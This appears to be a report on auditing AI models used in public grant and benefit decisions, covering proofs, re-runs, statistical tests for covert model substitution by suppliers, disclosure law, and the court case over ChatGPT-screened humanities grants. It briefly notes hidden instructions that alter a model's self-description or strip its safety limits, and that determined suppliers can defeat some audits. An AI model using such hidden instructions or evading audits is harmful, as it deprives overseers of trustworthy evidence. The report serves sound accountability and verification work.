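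The proposed remedy is to test the model on data that are independent of both the model and its training data. For a grant scheme, the supplier should commit to the model before the audit office draws applications that the supplier has never seen. The office should not reuse those applications once the supplier has learned much about them. A fixed set of old applications is still useful for noticing accidental changes after a software update, but a supplier who knows the set could prepare for it.

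### Proofs compared with secure hardware

Proofs require less trust than attestation because they depend on published mathematics and on software that several people can inspect, though the software can still have bugs. FlashProve proves the security of its protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but according to Solberg it only tests the code that runs the protocol. Like attestation, proofs depend on an honest manifest and do not show whether a reviewer read anything.

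On recent graphics processors, secure hardware adds only a fraction of the model's normal running time, while a cryptographic proof adds many times as much. The hardware also lets a fund use a model that works with ordinary decimal numbers. An agency that scores claims every day would probably choose hardware, while a grant fund with an open-weight model can reasonably consider proofs for its appeals.

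No tribunal member will follow the proof, which consists of 1.37 million messages for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B. An expert can explain the statement being proved and run the checking program in front of both parties, and the applicant's expert can run it too. Solberg has released the code, and the check needs one processor core and no copy of the weights. An attestation report from a well-known chip maker is easier to describe, but if the applicant argues that the fund tampered with the chip, the appeal body must settle a harder technical question.

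Courts already have procedures for machine-generated evidence. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) explain in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* that a party in US federal court must first show enough to support a finding that the item is what they claim. The rules allow certain records from an electronic process to be admitted without outside evidence of authenticity. The court then decides how much weight to give them. A valid proof should carry great weight as evidence that the declared model gives a particular score, but no weight on whether the applicant deserved that score.

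### Proving only the rules and the pass mark

A fund can also combine the methods by taking the model's three criterion scores from secure hardware or a protected log and using a proof only for the weights, the total and the pass mark. This would expose the error in case 417 with very little computation. But if the fund publishes its weights, the applicant can do the same check with a calculator, so the proof adds nothing. Even if the fund keeps the weights secret, two applicants can work them out from their results.

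The design is more useful where the rule has to stay secret and applicants never see the scores. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues proposed combining commitments with zero-knowledge proofs for such decisions. A benefits agency that refers claims for fraud review could commit to its threshold and to each claimant's risk score. It could then prove to a claimant that their score was above the threshold, and to an auditor that it had applied the same threshold to everyone, without revealing the threshold or any score. The agency would still need separate evidence that the declared model had produced the scores.

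## Running the assessment again and testing the model from outside

A fund that used neither secure hardware nor a proof system may still be able to show what it did. If it kept the model and the full prompt, an expert can run the assessment again and compare the results. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, an auditor can send test prompts to the service and check whether the answers fit the declared model. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so both checks have to allow for that variation.

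### Why the same prompt can give different scores

Some of the variation comes from random sampling, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time.

In practice, running a model again on the same input often doesn't produce the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a large open-weight model, given the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them began to give the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

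Running the assessment again can give a different score because of rounding, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. A server normally handles requests in batches, and its software divides the work in whatever way is fastest for a batch of that size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. With one request, the software may split the sum between two parts of the processor and calculate (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, there is enough work for both parts without splitting any sum, so each part adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in order. An applicant's score can therefore depend on how many other applications the server was handling at the time.

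These differences are tiny. According to *MarginGate* (2026), they rarely change a token, and when they do, the model's two leading candidates for that token are almost tied. In a grant assessment, the tie might be between a quality score of 71 and one of 72, or between two words early in the written reasons that lead to different conclusions.

### The cost of repeatable results

An operator can remove this variation by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts were identical. Random sampling can also be repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the SGLang serving software that accepts a seed with each request, so the same prompt and seed give the same text even above temperature 0.

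Software that makes a model's output repeatable runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab's test job took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with its better repeatable version. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34%. Zhao and colleagues found that such methods could cut how much work a server handles by up to 74%. Their own system runs each prompt separately and then pads every later batch to one fixed size. It handled between 15% and 324% more work than the usual repeatable methods.

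A grant fund can easily accept the extra time that repeatable answers take. A scoring round that takes ten hours would take about 13 and a half hours with LMSYS's average slowdown, or 38 hours in the worst case that Zhao and colleagues report. Commercial suppliers have more reason to refuse, because one customer's need for repeatable answers can slow down service for the others. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, but the server's total output fell by 56%.

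Zhao and colleagues guarantee repeatability only when the weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among processors stay the same. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the program that schedules requests and stores intermediate results must behave consistently, because it determines what the processor receives.

An expert may be able to reproduce an assessment exactly even if the fund used ordinary software. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested two widely used serving programs without modifying them. The results matched to the last bit as long as the type of processor, the software versions, the number format, the division among processors and the batch size stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes while the system runs, and recording it takes one whole number per output step. Some compressed models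 were an exception, because their software adds numbers in whatever order the parts of the processor finish.

Cankaya also found that the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference. An expert re-running case 417 would need to know how many applications the server was handling at each step, but would not need to see them. If the declared rubric had been falsely entered in the log, a re-run with that rubric and the recorded seed would almost certainly expose the false entry by producing text that differed from the stored output.

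### Comparing a stored output within a tolerance

An exact re-run is impossible if the fund did not record its batch sizes or has since replaced its processors. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a comparison that allows for small rounding differences. The comparison requires the prompt, the stored output, the seed and a trusted copy of the declared model.

1. The expert feeds the prompt and the whole stored output into the trusted copy. This is faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.
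2. For each position, the software calculates which token the trusted copy would have picked with the same seed.
3. If that token matches the stored one, the gap at that position is zero. If not, the software measures how far the stored token fell behind.
4. The software averages the gaps and compares the result with a threshold, which the expert has set beforehand using outputs known to be honest.

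For the sampling method that most serving software uses, the gap is

gap = (*ℓ*ₚ + *T* · *g*ₚ) − (*ℓ*ₛ + *T* · *g*ₛ)

where *p* is the token that the trusted copy prefers and *s* is the stored token. The model gives each token a raw score *ℓ*, *T* is the temperature, and the software derives the random number *g* for each token from the seed. Suppose the preferred token comes to 14.20 and the stored one to 14.17. A gap of 0.03 is the kind of difference that rounding produces. If the stored token came to only 11, rounding would be a poor explanation.

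In tests with three open-weight models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the operator had been honest. The method separated honest outputs from those of a model compressed to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took more text. Karvonen and colleagues typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of the model's working memory alone. For one of the models, they could not reliably detect a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, when the honest outputs came from a mixture of processors. They could detect it reliably when the expert used the same type of processor and software as the operator.

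A fund should therefore keep the model's written reasons as well as its scores. A justification of 300 tokens, roughly 225 words, could be enough to reveal from one application that a heavily compressed model was used, whereas the three scores 72, 44 and 65 contain almost no evidence about which model produced them. To detect a subtler change, the expert would have to combine the outputs from several applications.

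The same comparison should also help with a changed rubric, though Karvonen and colleagues did not test that case. The expert could replay the stored output once with the declared rubric in the prompt and once with the draft rubric, and see which fits the output better.

If the fund did not keep the seed, the expert can measure how likely the trusted copy would be to produce the stored text. Detecting some changes this way, including compression, takes about five to ten times as much text as a check with the seed. Another approach is to store compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations at the time of the assessment. These can reveal 4-bit compression within two tokens. However, they show only that the model could have processed the text, which someone could have written by hand and run through the model afterwards.

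All these methods need agreement on how outputs can vary between honest runs. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes measuring every output against an ideal calculation without rounding errors. Outputs from honest runs should fall within a predictable distance of it, and those from a substituted or heavily compressed model should fall further away.

### Judging a score by repeated runs

Sometimes the fund still has the model, the application and the rubric, but has kept only the score from the original run. An expert can then run the assessment many times with new seeds to see how unusual that score was.

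Suppose the expert runs case 417 a hundred times under the declared rubric, and the totals average 64.3 with a standard deviation of 2. The decision letter's score of 59.4 is 2.45 standard deviations below that average. If the totals follow a bell curve, a run would score 59.4 or lower about 0.7% of the time, so the letter's score is strong evidence that the fund departed from its procedure.

In a round of 1,200 honest assessments, about nine applicants would score this far below their own average by bad luck, and unlucky applicants are the most likely to complain, so the result does not mean there is a 99.3% probability of a departure from the declared procedure. The result is more convincing here because the applicant had a specific suspicion before anybody ran the test. The expert can test that suspicion directly by running the assessment with the draft rubric. If those runs average 59.4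 with the same spread, the score in the letter is about 20 times as likely under the draft as under the declared rubric. Without this comparison, the low score could equally have come from a different model or a missing page.

The result could also be inconclusive. Suppose the runs under the declared rubric average 61 instead of 64.3. About 31% of them then fall below the pass mark of 60, and about 21% score 59.4 or lower. The original score is then unremarkable, so the re-run can't show whether there was a substitution. But it does show that chance decided the case, because the same application, model and rubric would have passed more than two times in three.

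A fund can reduce the effect of chance by declaring in advance that the score will be the average of several runs. With ten independent runs, an application whose long-run average is 61 would fall below 60 only about 6% of the time.

Both sides should agree on the number of runs, the prompts and the threshold before the expert starts. Otherwise, either side could keep asking for more runs until the average moved in its favour. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a hundred runs are plenty, since they estimate the average to within about 0.4 points.

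### When the supplier has retired the model

Re-running an assessment requires the model to still be available. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, examined 22 models that three suppliers had retired or scheduled for retirement. The median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months, and 17 of the 22 lasted less than two years. A fund that adopted a typical model six months after its release would have about ten months left to score applications and finish appeals.

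The end date also depends on who hosts the model. Anthropic withdrew two versions of its Claude model from its own services in February 2026, but they stayed available longer through Google Cloud. The declaration should therefore name the hosting service as well as the model version.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but Ku and Siddiqui point out that neither this duty nor the separate duty to keep logs requires anybody to keep the model available.

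A replacement model's answers are poor evidence of what the old model would have decided, even if the supplier recommends the replacement. Ku and Siddiqui compared the decisions of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends as its replacement, on 50 test cases. The older model approved 23 cases and the replacement only six. They disagreed on 19 cases, or 38%. Where the data included three runs of the same model on the same case, the decision varied in only 2% of model-case pairs.

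The 38% is not a general estimate of how much successors differ, because Ku and Siddiqui made the comparison afterwards from existing data, and the two models had run with different answer-length limits and reasoning settings. But it does show that an appeal body should not assume a replacement is equivalent. If a successor gave case 417 a score of 64, the applicant would learn very little about the score given on 14 July.

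Ku and Siddiqui propose that organisations assemble a preservation package while the model is still running. Besides the ordinary assessment record, a fund would need to keep the following.

- The model itself, or a documented arrangement for running it later. A supplier of a closed model could deposit a copy with an independent custodian.
- Repeated runs of the same case, with all the raw outputs, to show how much the scores vary.
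- Tests of foreseeable questions, such as how a borderline application scores under an earlier draft of the rubric. The fund should fix the method before it sees the results.
- A list of the questions that nobody will be able to answer once the model has gone.

The number of repeated runs should depend on how precise the answer needs to be. If 30 runs all give the same decision, the true rate of changed decisions could still be as high as about 11%. Bringing that upper limit below 2.4% takes 157 unchanged runs, assuming the runs are independent. A fund is unlikely to do this for all 1,200 applications, but it could for those closest to the pass mark.

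The package would let an appeal body answer the questions that the fund anticipated. If the applicant later suspects that the software dropped a particular table, and the fund never tested the application with that table restored, nobody can find out what difference the omission made to the score. The stored explanation cannot provide this information either. In the tests that Ku and Siddiqui re-examined, the wording of a model's reasons often changed between runs even when the decision stayed the same. They treat such text as model output, not as independent evidence of why the model decided as it did.

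### How to test a supplier's service

A fund that buys its assessments from a commercial service may have no copy of the model to re-run. It can ask the service to score the application again, but the service may have changed the model since the first assessment. An auditor can instead test which model the service is running.

The test starts from the assumption that the supplier is honest, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. For every prompt *x* and possible answer *y*, it states that

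P_service(*y* | *x*) = P_declared(*y* | *x*)

The auditor starts by assuming that the service gives each answer as often as the declared model would. The auditor then collects answers from the service and calculates how well they fit this assumption. If the fit is bad enough, the auditor rejects the assumption and flags the service.

Two numbers describe how good such a test is. The false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an honest service, and the power is the probability of flagging a service that has substituted another model. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 69%, a test would wrongly flag 5 of every 100 honest services and miss 31 of every 100 dishonest ones. The false-alarm rate means little without the power, because a test that never flagged any service would have no false alarms.

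Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found serious weaknesses in several simple tests for detecting a substituted model. Classifiers that can tell different models apart by their style were no better than guessing when the substitute was a compressed version of the same model. Exam-style benchmarks also struggled to separate the two. On one test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%. Asking the model what it was did not help, because models could give at most their family name and developer, and a hidden instruction could change even that answer.

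They also compared the answers of commercial services with those of a local copy, both set to always choose the most likely token. Over 100 prompts, the texts never matched exactly. A more sophisticated test compares the distributions of two sets of answers. It detected complete replacement of larger models, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, it flagged the service about as often as it would an honest one.

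The strongest evidence came from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. These are sensitive enough to reveal compression, but many suppliers don't release them.

### Tests that use only the text

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a more sensitive test for services that return only text. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the auditor obtains one answer from the service and 100 from a trusted local copy of the declared model. Software scores each answer by how unlikely its tokens are according to the local copy, then ranks the service's answer among the other 100.

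If the service runs the declared model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. A single answer that is more unexpected than 97 of the local ones doesn't show a problem, since this should happen occasionally. If it happened for 30 of the 100 prompts, the auditor would have good reason to think the service was running a different model.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over all substitution rates from 0% to 100%. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for three models compressed to 4 bits. For 8-bit versions it was only between 0.05 and 0.13, close to what the 5% false-alarm rate alone would produce. The test was much better at detecting hidden instructions that removed a model's safety limits, with averages of about 0.86 to 0.90.

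It also flagged two commercial services that ran a small Llama model, but this does not prove that either had substituted a different model. Honest suppliers use different temperatures and other settings, often without documenting them, and some add their own instructions.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that allows for these differences. The software calculates how unlikely each answer is under the declared model, then finds the temperature at which the answers as a whole look typical. This corrects for any change that affects all the answers alike. The software then counts the answers that are still too unlikely by more than three standard deviations, which are likely to come from another model. The auditor sets the threshold by running the declared model locally with a range of legitimate settings. In one experiment, the test flagged a service if more than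 seven of 200 answers were this unlikely.

The test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.069 on each of the 26 commercial services that the researchers classed as honest. To measure power, they mixed real answers from substitute models with answers from the declared model. When a substitute supplied 10% of the answers and the auditor sent 200 requests, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. The table shows the ten settings in which the declared model was Qwen3.8-27B.

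| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Power with answers of up to 30 tokens | Power with answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model with a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
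| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |

The test is weakest when the substitute is the previous release of the same model. This matters for public bodies because a supplier is more likely to confuse two versions of one model, or move customers between them, than to use a rival's product. In the worst setting, power stayed at or below 0.07 even when more requests were sent. Mei and colleagues tested substitution rates of up to 25%, so their results do not show how well the test would detect a complete switch between releases. Services that used 4-bit weights also passed almost every test that used short answers.

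Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took between two and eight minutes on a graphics processor. Audits are cheap enough to repeat, but repeating them produces more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, an auditor who tested an honest service on 30 working days should expect about two false alarms. After a flag, the auditor should therefore test again with new prompts and question the supplier before anybody alleges substitution. A determined supplier can defeat some of these tests, and Cai and colleagues found no software-only method that was reliable against such a supplier.

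A test in November shows what the service is running in November, which may not be what it ran on 14 July. The auditor should therefore send test prompts during the scoring round, preferably through the fund's own account, since a supplier might treat other customers differently.

The tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues also require the declared model's weights, so they can't be used on most closed commercial models. For those models, an auditor can record the service's answers to a set of prompts when the fund approves it, then repeat the prompts later in the round and compare the answers. This could reveal a change, although the test of this kind that Cai and colleagues tried was not very sensitive. It would not establish which model the service was running at the start.

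### Who can run each check

| Check | What it requires | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact re-run | The model, software, full prompt, seed and batch sizes | An expert with the fund's files |
| Replay within a tolerance | The model, full prompt and stored output, preferably with the seed | An expert with the fund's files |
| Repeated runs | The model and full prompt | The same expert, or an applicant if the fund has published everything |
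| Test of a supplier's service | Permission to send a few hundred prompts and, for the best tests, the model's weights | An auditor or the fund itself |

An applicant who has only the number 59.4 cannot run any of these checks. One score is a single draw from an unknown distribution, and the applicant cannot use the fund's system to get more scores. If the fund used an open-weight model and has published the prompt and the rubric, the applicant could rent a graphics processor, score their own application a hundred times and take the results to the appeal body. They would still need to know exactly what text the model received.

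An auditor with access to the supplier's service can collect as many answers as the test requires, but testing the model does not show which rubric the fund used. In case 417 the fund ran the declared model with the wrong rubric, a draft. The fund sent the rubric as part of its prompt, so every answer from the supplier's service would still have fitted the declared model. To detect the draft, the auditor would need the fund's stored prompts or permission to submit test applications to the fund's own scoring system. From the criterion scores and totals for a few of those applications, the auditor could calculate the weights of 40%, 40% and 20%.

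## How an applicant finds out what was used

The applicant who received 59.4 needs the fund's files before an expert can check anything. There are five legal ways to get them. The table shows the usual rules, but the details differ between countries.

| Route | Who can use it | What it yields | What the public body can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the body used AI | People covered by a law that requires notice | The fact that it used AI, and perhaps the tool's role | Usually the version, prompt and settings |
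| Reasons for the decision | Whoever received the decision, if the law requires reasons | The stated grounds, sometimes with scores | Internal working papers |
| Access to personal data | Living individuals | Their own data, including scores and comments | Other people's data, some trade secrets, many fraud scores |
| Freedom of information | Anyone, including a company | Documents about the scheme | Commercial secrets, and details that would help fraudsters |
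| Disclosure in litigation | A party to a court case | Relevant documents and sworn testimony | Confidential legal advice |

Applicants tend to try the routes in roughly this order, because the later ones cost more and take longer.

### Notice and written reasons

In the United States, notice is part of due process, the constitutional rule that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away a person's liberty or property. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and a hearing, before the state stops their payments. Because this protection depends on already having an entitlement, due process does little for a researcher whose application for a competitive grant is rejected.

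British benefit claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, according to Counsel. But a risk score that sends a claim to staff for review comes before that decision, and the explanation may not mention it.

Research applicants in Britain have a weaker position. When the Institute of Dental Surgery lost public funding because of a low research rating, it challenged the rating, and the High Court held that the funding council did not have to give reasons for what was essentially an academic judgement. No court appears to have decided whether this also applies to scoring by a model, but a fund would find it harder to rely on the case there, because no academic would have exercised any judgement.

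An applicant may receive a full statement of reasons and still not see how the decision was made. When a California county decides a claim for CalFresh, the state's food benefit, it must send the claimant a notice explaining the legal basis. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, point out that this notice is often the only visible justification, because the process behind it may be automated or otherwise hidden. They built software that translates the eligibility rules, the county's explanation and the facts of the case into logical constraints, then tests whether all of them can be true together. If they can't, it identifies the legal provisions in conflict. The researchers took their material from 50 published appeal decisions, covering income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status.

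A conflict means that the stated reasons do not legally justify the decision, though the claimant may still have been ineligible for another reason. A notice can pass the test even if the county used the wrong program or an outdated version, because the software compares the explanation with the law and does not check how the county reached its decision.

### Access to personal data in the EU

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person can ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. The request is normally free, and the organisation has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. In 2023 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a patient could obtain their medical records from a dentist this way without giving a reason, even if they wanted them for a claim against the dentist.

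The Court has interpreted personal data broadly. In Nowak (2017), it held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a researcher's criterion scores, the model's written justification and any reviewer's comments should count too. In case 417, an access request would therefore give the applicant the three criterion scores. If the fund has published its weights, those scores are enough to show that the wrong rubric was used.

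Two other judgments from 2023 help with the rest of the assessment record. In one, the Court held that a copy must reproduce the data faithfully and intelligibly, which can mean handing over extracts or whole documents if the person needs them to understand the data. An applicant could use this to ask for the exact text the model received. In the other, about a Finnish bank, the Court held that a customer could learn when and why staff had looked at their data, though not normally the names of the staff. An applicant who suspects that nobody read a proposal before it was rejected could therefore ask for the dates on which anyone opened it.

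The rubric is harder to obtain, because a scoring rule that applies to everybody isn't data about one applicant, just as the exam questions in Nowak were not data about the candidate. The rubric's fingerprint in the log of case 417 might be data about the applicant, since it is part of a record about that person, but a fund could reasonably dispute this.

Companies have no rights under Article 15 because the GDPR protects only people. If a fund refuses a business subsidy, the company's founder can ask for the model's comments on their experience, but the company cannot ask for its score. For research grants, the formal applicant is often a university, but the proposal and the track record belong to a named researcher, who has a good claim to the comments and scores about them.

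### The Court of Justice on scores and trade secrets

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation can make them only if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed, or legislation permits them and contains safeguards. Article 15 entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved in such decisions.

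The Court of Justice's ruling in SCHUFA (C-634/21, December 2023) made it harder for an organisation to escape these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A German credit agency had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, it explained the method in outline but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the lender would owe an explanation it could not give, while the agency, which knew how the score worked, would owe none.

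A public body that buys scores from a supplier and nearly always follows them is in much the same position as that lender. If the body runs the model itself, the argument is less direct, but a claimant can still say that the officer's approval changed nothing.

Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

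The credit agency had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that an organisation that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access in advance whenever a business secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision had generally done.

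This would work well for a fund that has published only a commitment to its rubric. The authority could open the commitment and check the hash without showing the rubric to the applicant. But the authority would have to think of this check itself, because the Court required an explanation of the procedure that the organisation applied and did not say how to verify that explanation.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

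Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of the gap left by the GDPR because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. It applies when a body bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can require a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so someone entitled to the same explanation under the GDPR would rely on the GDPR instead.

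The Act's high-risk list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A tool that performs only a narrow preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk class unless it profiles people. Tools that score claimants by their circumstances generally do profile them.

Research grants and business subsidies are not on the list, so a company refused an innovation grant has no claim under Article 86. The Act might still cover a research fund if its scheme selected people for jobs or university places, which the Act lists separately.

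Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules for benefits systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These rules include a duty on the agency to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so a claimant who relies on it before December 2027 will probably face a dispute about whether it has any effect yet. Under the Act as originally adopted, public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless they change the design significantly first.

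Once Article 86 applies, it will help a claimant who doesn't know whether AI played any part in the decision. It will be less help to a claimant who knows AI was used but doubts the details, because it gives no right to see the model's version, the prompt or the logs that the Act requires agencies to keep.

### The UK's new rules and its fraud exemptions

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules came into force in February 2026. They let organisations automate significant decisions more freely than before, with tighter limits where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must give the person affected information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it.

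The rejected CRANE applicants could make a respectable argument under these rules. AI reportedly rejected their proposals without anyone reading them, so no human was involved at that stage. They would also have to show that losing the chance of an award of up to £50,000 affected the researcher personally in a way comparable to a legal effect. This is less certain, especially where the university was the applicant.

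Benefit claimants face a larger obstacle. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets government departments and housing benefit authorities withhold the risk classifications they give people to detect unlawful claims for public money, to the extent that releasing them would stop the system working effectively. A claimant whom the Advances Model has flagged may therefore get everything except the score. The 2025 Act also limits every access request to what a reasonable and proportionate search would find.

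Anyone, including companies and campaigners, can make a freedom of information request, but the law has a similar exception. Jake Hurfurt, a researcher at the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the Department for Work and Pensions for its data protection impact assessments on profiling, machine learning and AI in its fraud intelligence service. These set out how an organisation will use personal data and what could go wrong. According to Winson in Local Government Lawyer, the department first refused, then offered redacted copies after an internal review. It withheld the rest, saying that disclosure would harm the prevention and detection of crime. The Information Commissioner, who regulates freedom of information, upheld the refusal, and Hurfurt appealed to the First-tier Tribunal.

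The department's objection has some force, since a fraudster who knew which circumstances raised a risk score could avoid them. It is much weaker for a version number or a hash, which would not help anyone cheat. Even complete copies of these assessments would describe only how a tool was meant to be used, so a claimant would still need the record of their own case to find out which version had scored it.

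### Judgments from the Netherlands and Texas

Dutch administrative law comes closest to giving everyone affected the means to check a calculation. The government used a program called AERIUS to estimate how much nitrogen farms and other projects would deposit on protected nature areas, and permits depended on the results. Environmental groups challenged the scheme, and in May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that authorities that base a decision on such a program must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind it. They must publish them in full, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that others can have the results checked and contest them. The court was concerned that citizens would otherwise face the state in court on unequal terms.

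This duty doesn't depend on personal data, so a company or an interested neighbour can benefit from it as much as an individual. For a grant fund, it would most naturally cover the rubric, the scoring weights, the thresholds and the sources of data. Its requirements for a language model are less clear, because nobody chose the model's billions of weights one by one. The nearest equivalents are probably the model's version, the prompt and the sampling settings. Publishing them would let an outsider repeat the assessment, although the authority might have used something else in the original one.

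A Houston school district judged teachers partly by scores that a private company calculated from their pupils' test results. The district used low scores as a ground for dismissal. The company kept its equations and source code secret, and the district did not check the scores itself. The district told teachers that it would not correct a mistake promptly, because a new analysis could change every other teacher's score.

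In May 2017 a federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' due process claim. It accepted that anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code might make a score wrong, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The court said that if a public body bases such serious decisions on a secret algorithm, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy rather than make the company reveal its secrets. The parties later settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

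The Houston approach avoids a long dispute over trade secrets, but if a court strikes down a secret scoring system, the claimant may get a new decision without ever learning how the first one was made. The process that the Court of Justice set out in Dun and Bradstreet Austria is slower but more likely to give the claimant an explanation.

### The humanities grants

The litigation over terminated US humanities grants shows how much can stay hidden until a court orders disclosure. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars and organisations received letters ending grants worth over $100 million in total from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. One version of the letter told recipients that the agency was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda" and that exceptional circumstances made the usual notification process impossible, but it did not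 mention AI.

Judge Colleen McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts how the agency's staff first rated existing grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", which new executive orders had targeted. Two young officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had experience reviewing humanities projects.

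Fox looked for more grants to terminate among those the staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither official read the applications.

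ChatGPT's answers were often absurd. It classified a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes as DEI. It also classified a project to digitise books with movable flaps as DEI, on the grounds that the project would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts". Fox added the answers to the lists that he and Cavanaugh used to select grants.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had produced these explanations. He objected to ending grants whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but the two officials overruled him. DOGE staff then sent the letters under his name from an email address outside the agency. If a grant holder had asked McDonald whether the agency had used AI, he could have given a wrong answer in good faith.

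The grant holders sued in May 2025. The government produced 27 documents as the official record of the decision, all from the humanities agency. The documents contained no explanation of who had selected the grants or how, and nothing about keyword searches or ChatGPT. In July, Judge McMahon temporarily blocked the terminations without having any of this information. In December, she ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to produce material from DOGE and other bodies that had contributed to the decision.

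The government released about 3,700 more documents in January 2026, nine months after the letters. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, it withheld another 96 as legally privileged, but the judge rejected every ground for doing so. These documents and the officials' testimony revealed the prompt, the answers and the keywords.

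Some evidence may be permanently lost. McDonald testified that he had set messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete automatically within days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The grant holders asked the court to penalise the government for lost messages. The ChatGPT prompt and answers survived because they were in a spreadsheet. If Fox had typed the questions into a chat window and saved only the resulting list, people might never have found out how ChatGPT contributed.

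On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grant holders, finding that the terminations violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), the judge also rejected an attempt to blame ChatGPT for the discrimination. The agency has begun to restore the grants.

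The government appealed on 6 July. On 5 August, McMahon ordered 2.5% of the grant money to be held back in case the grant holders' lawyers are later awarded fees from it. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

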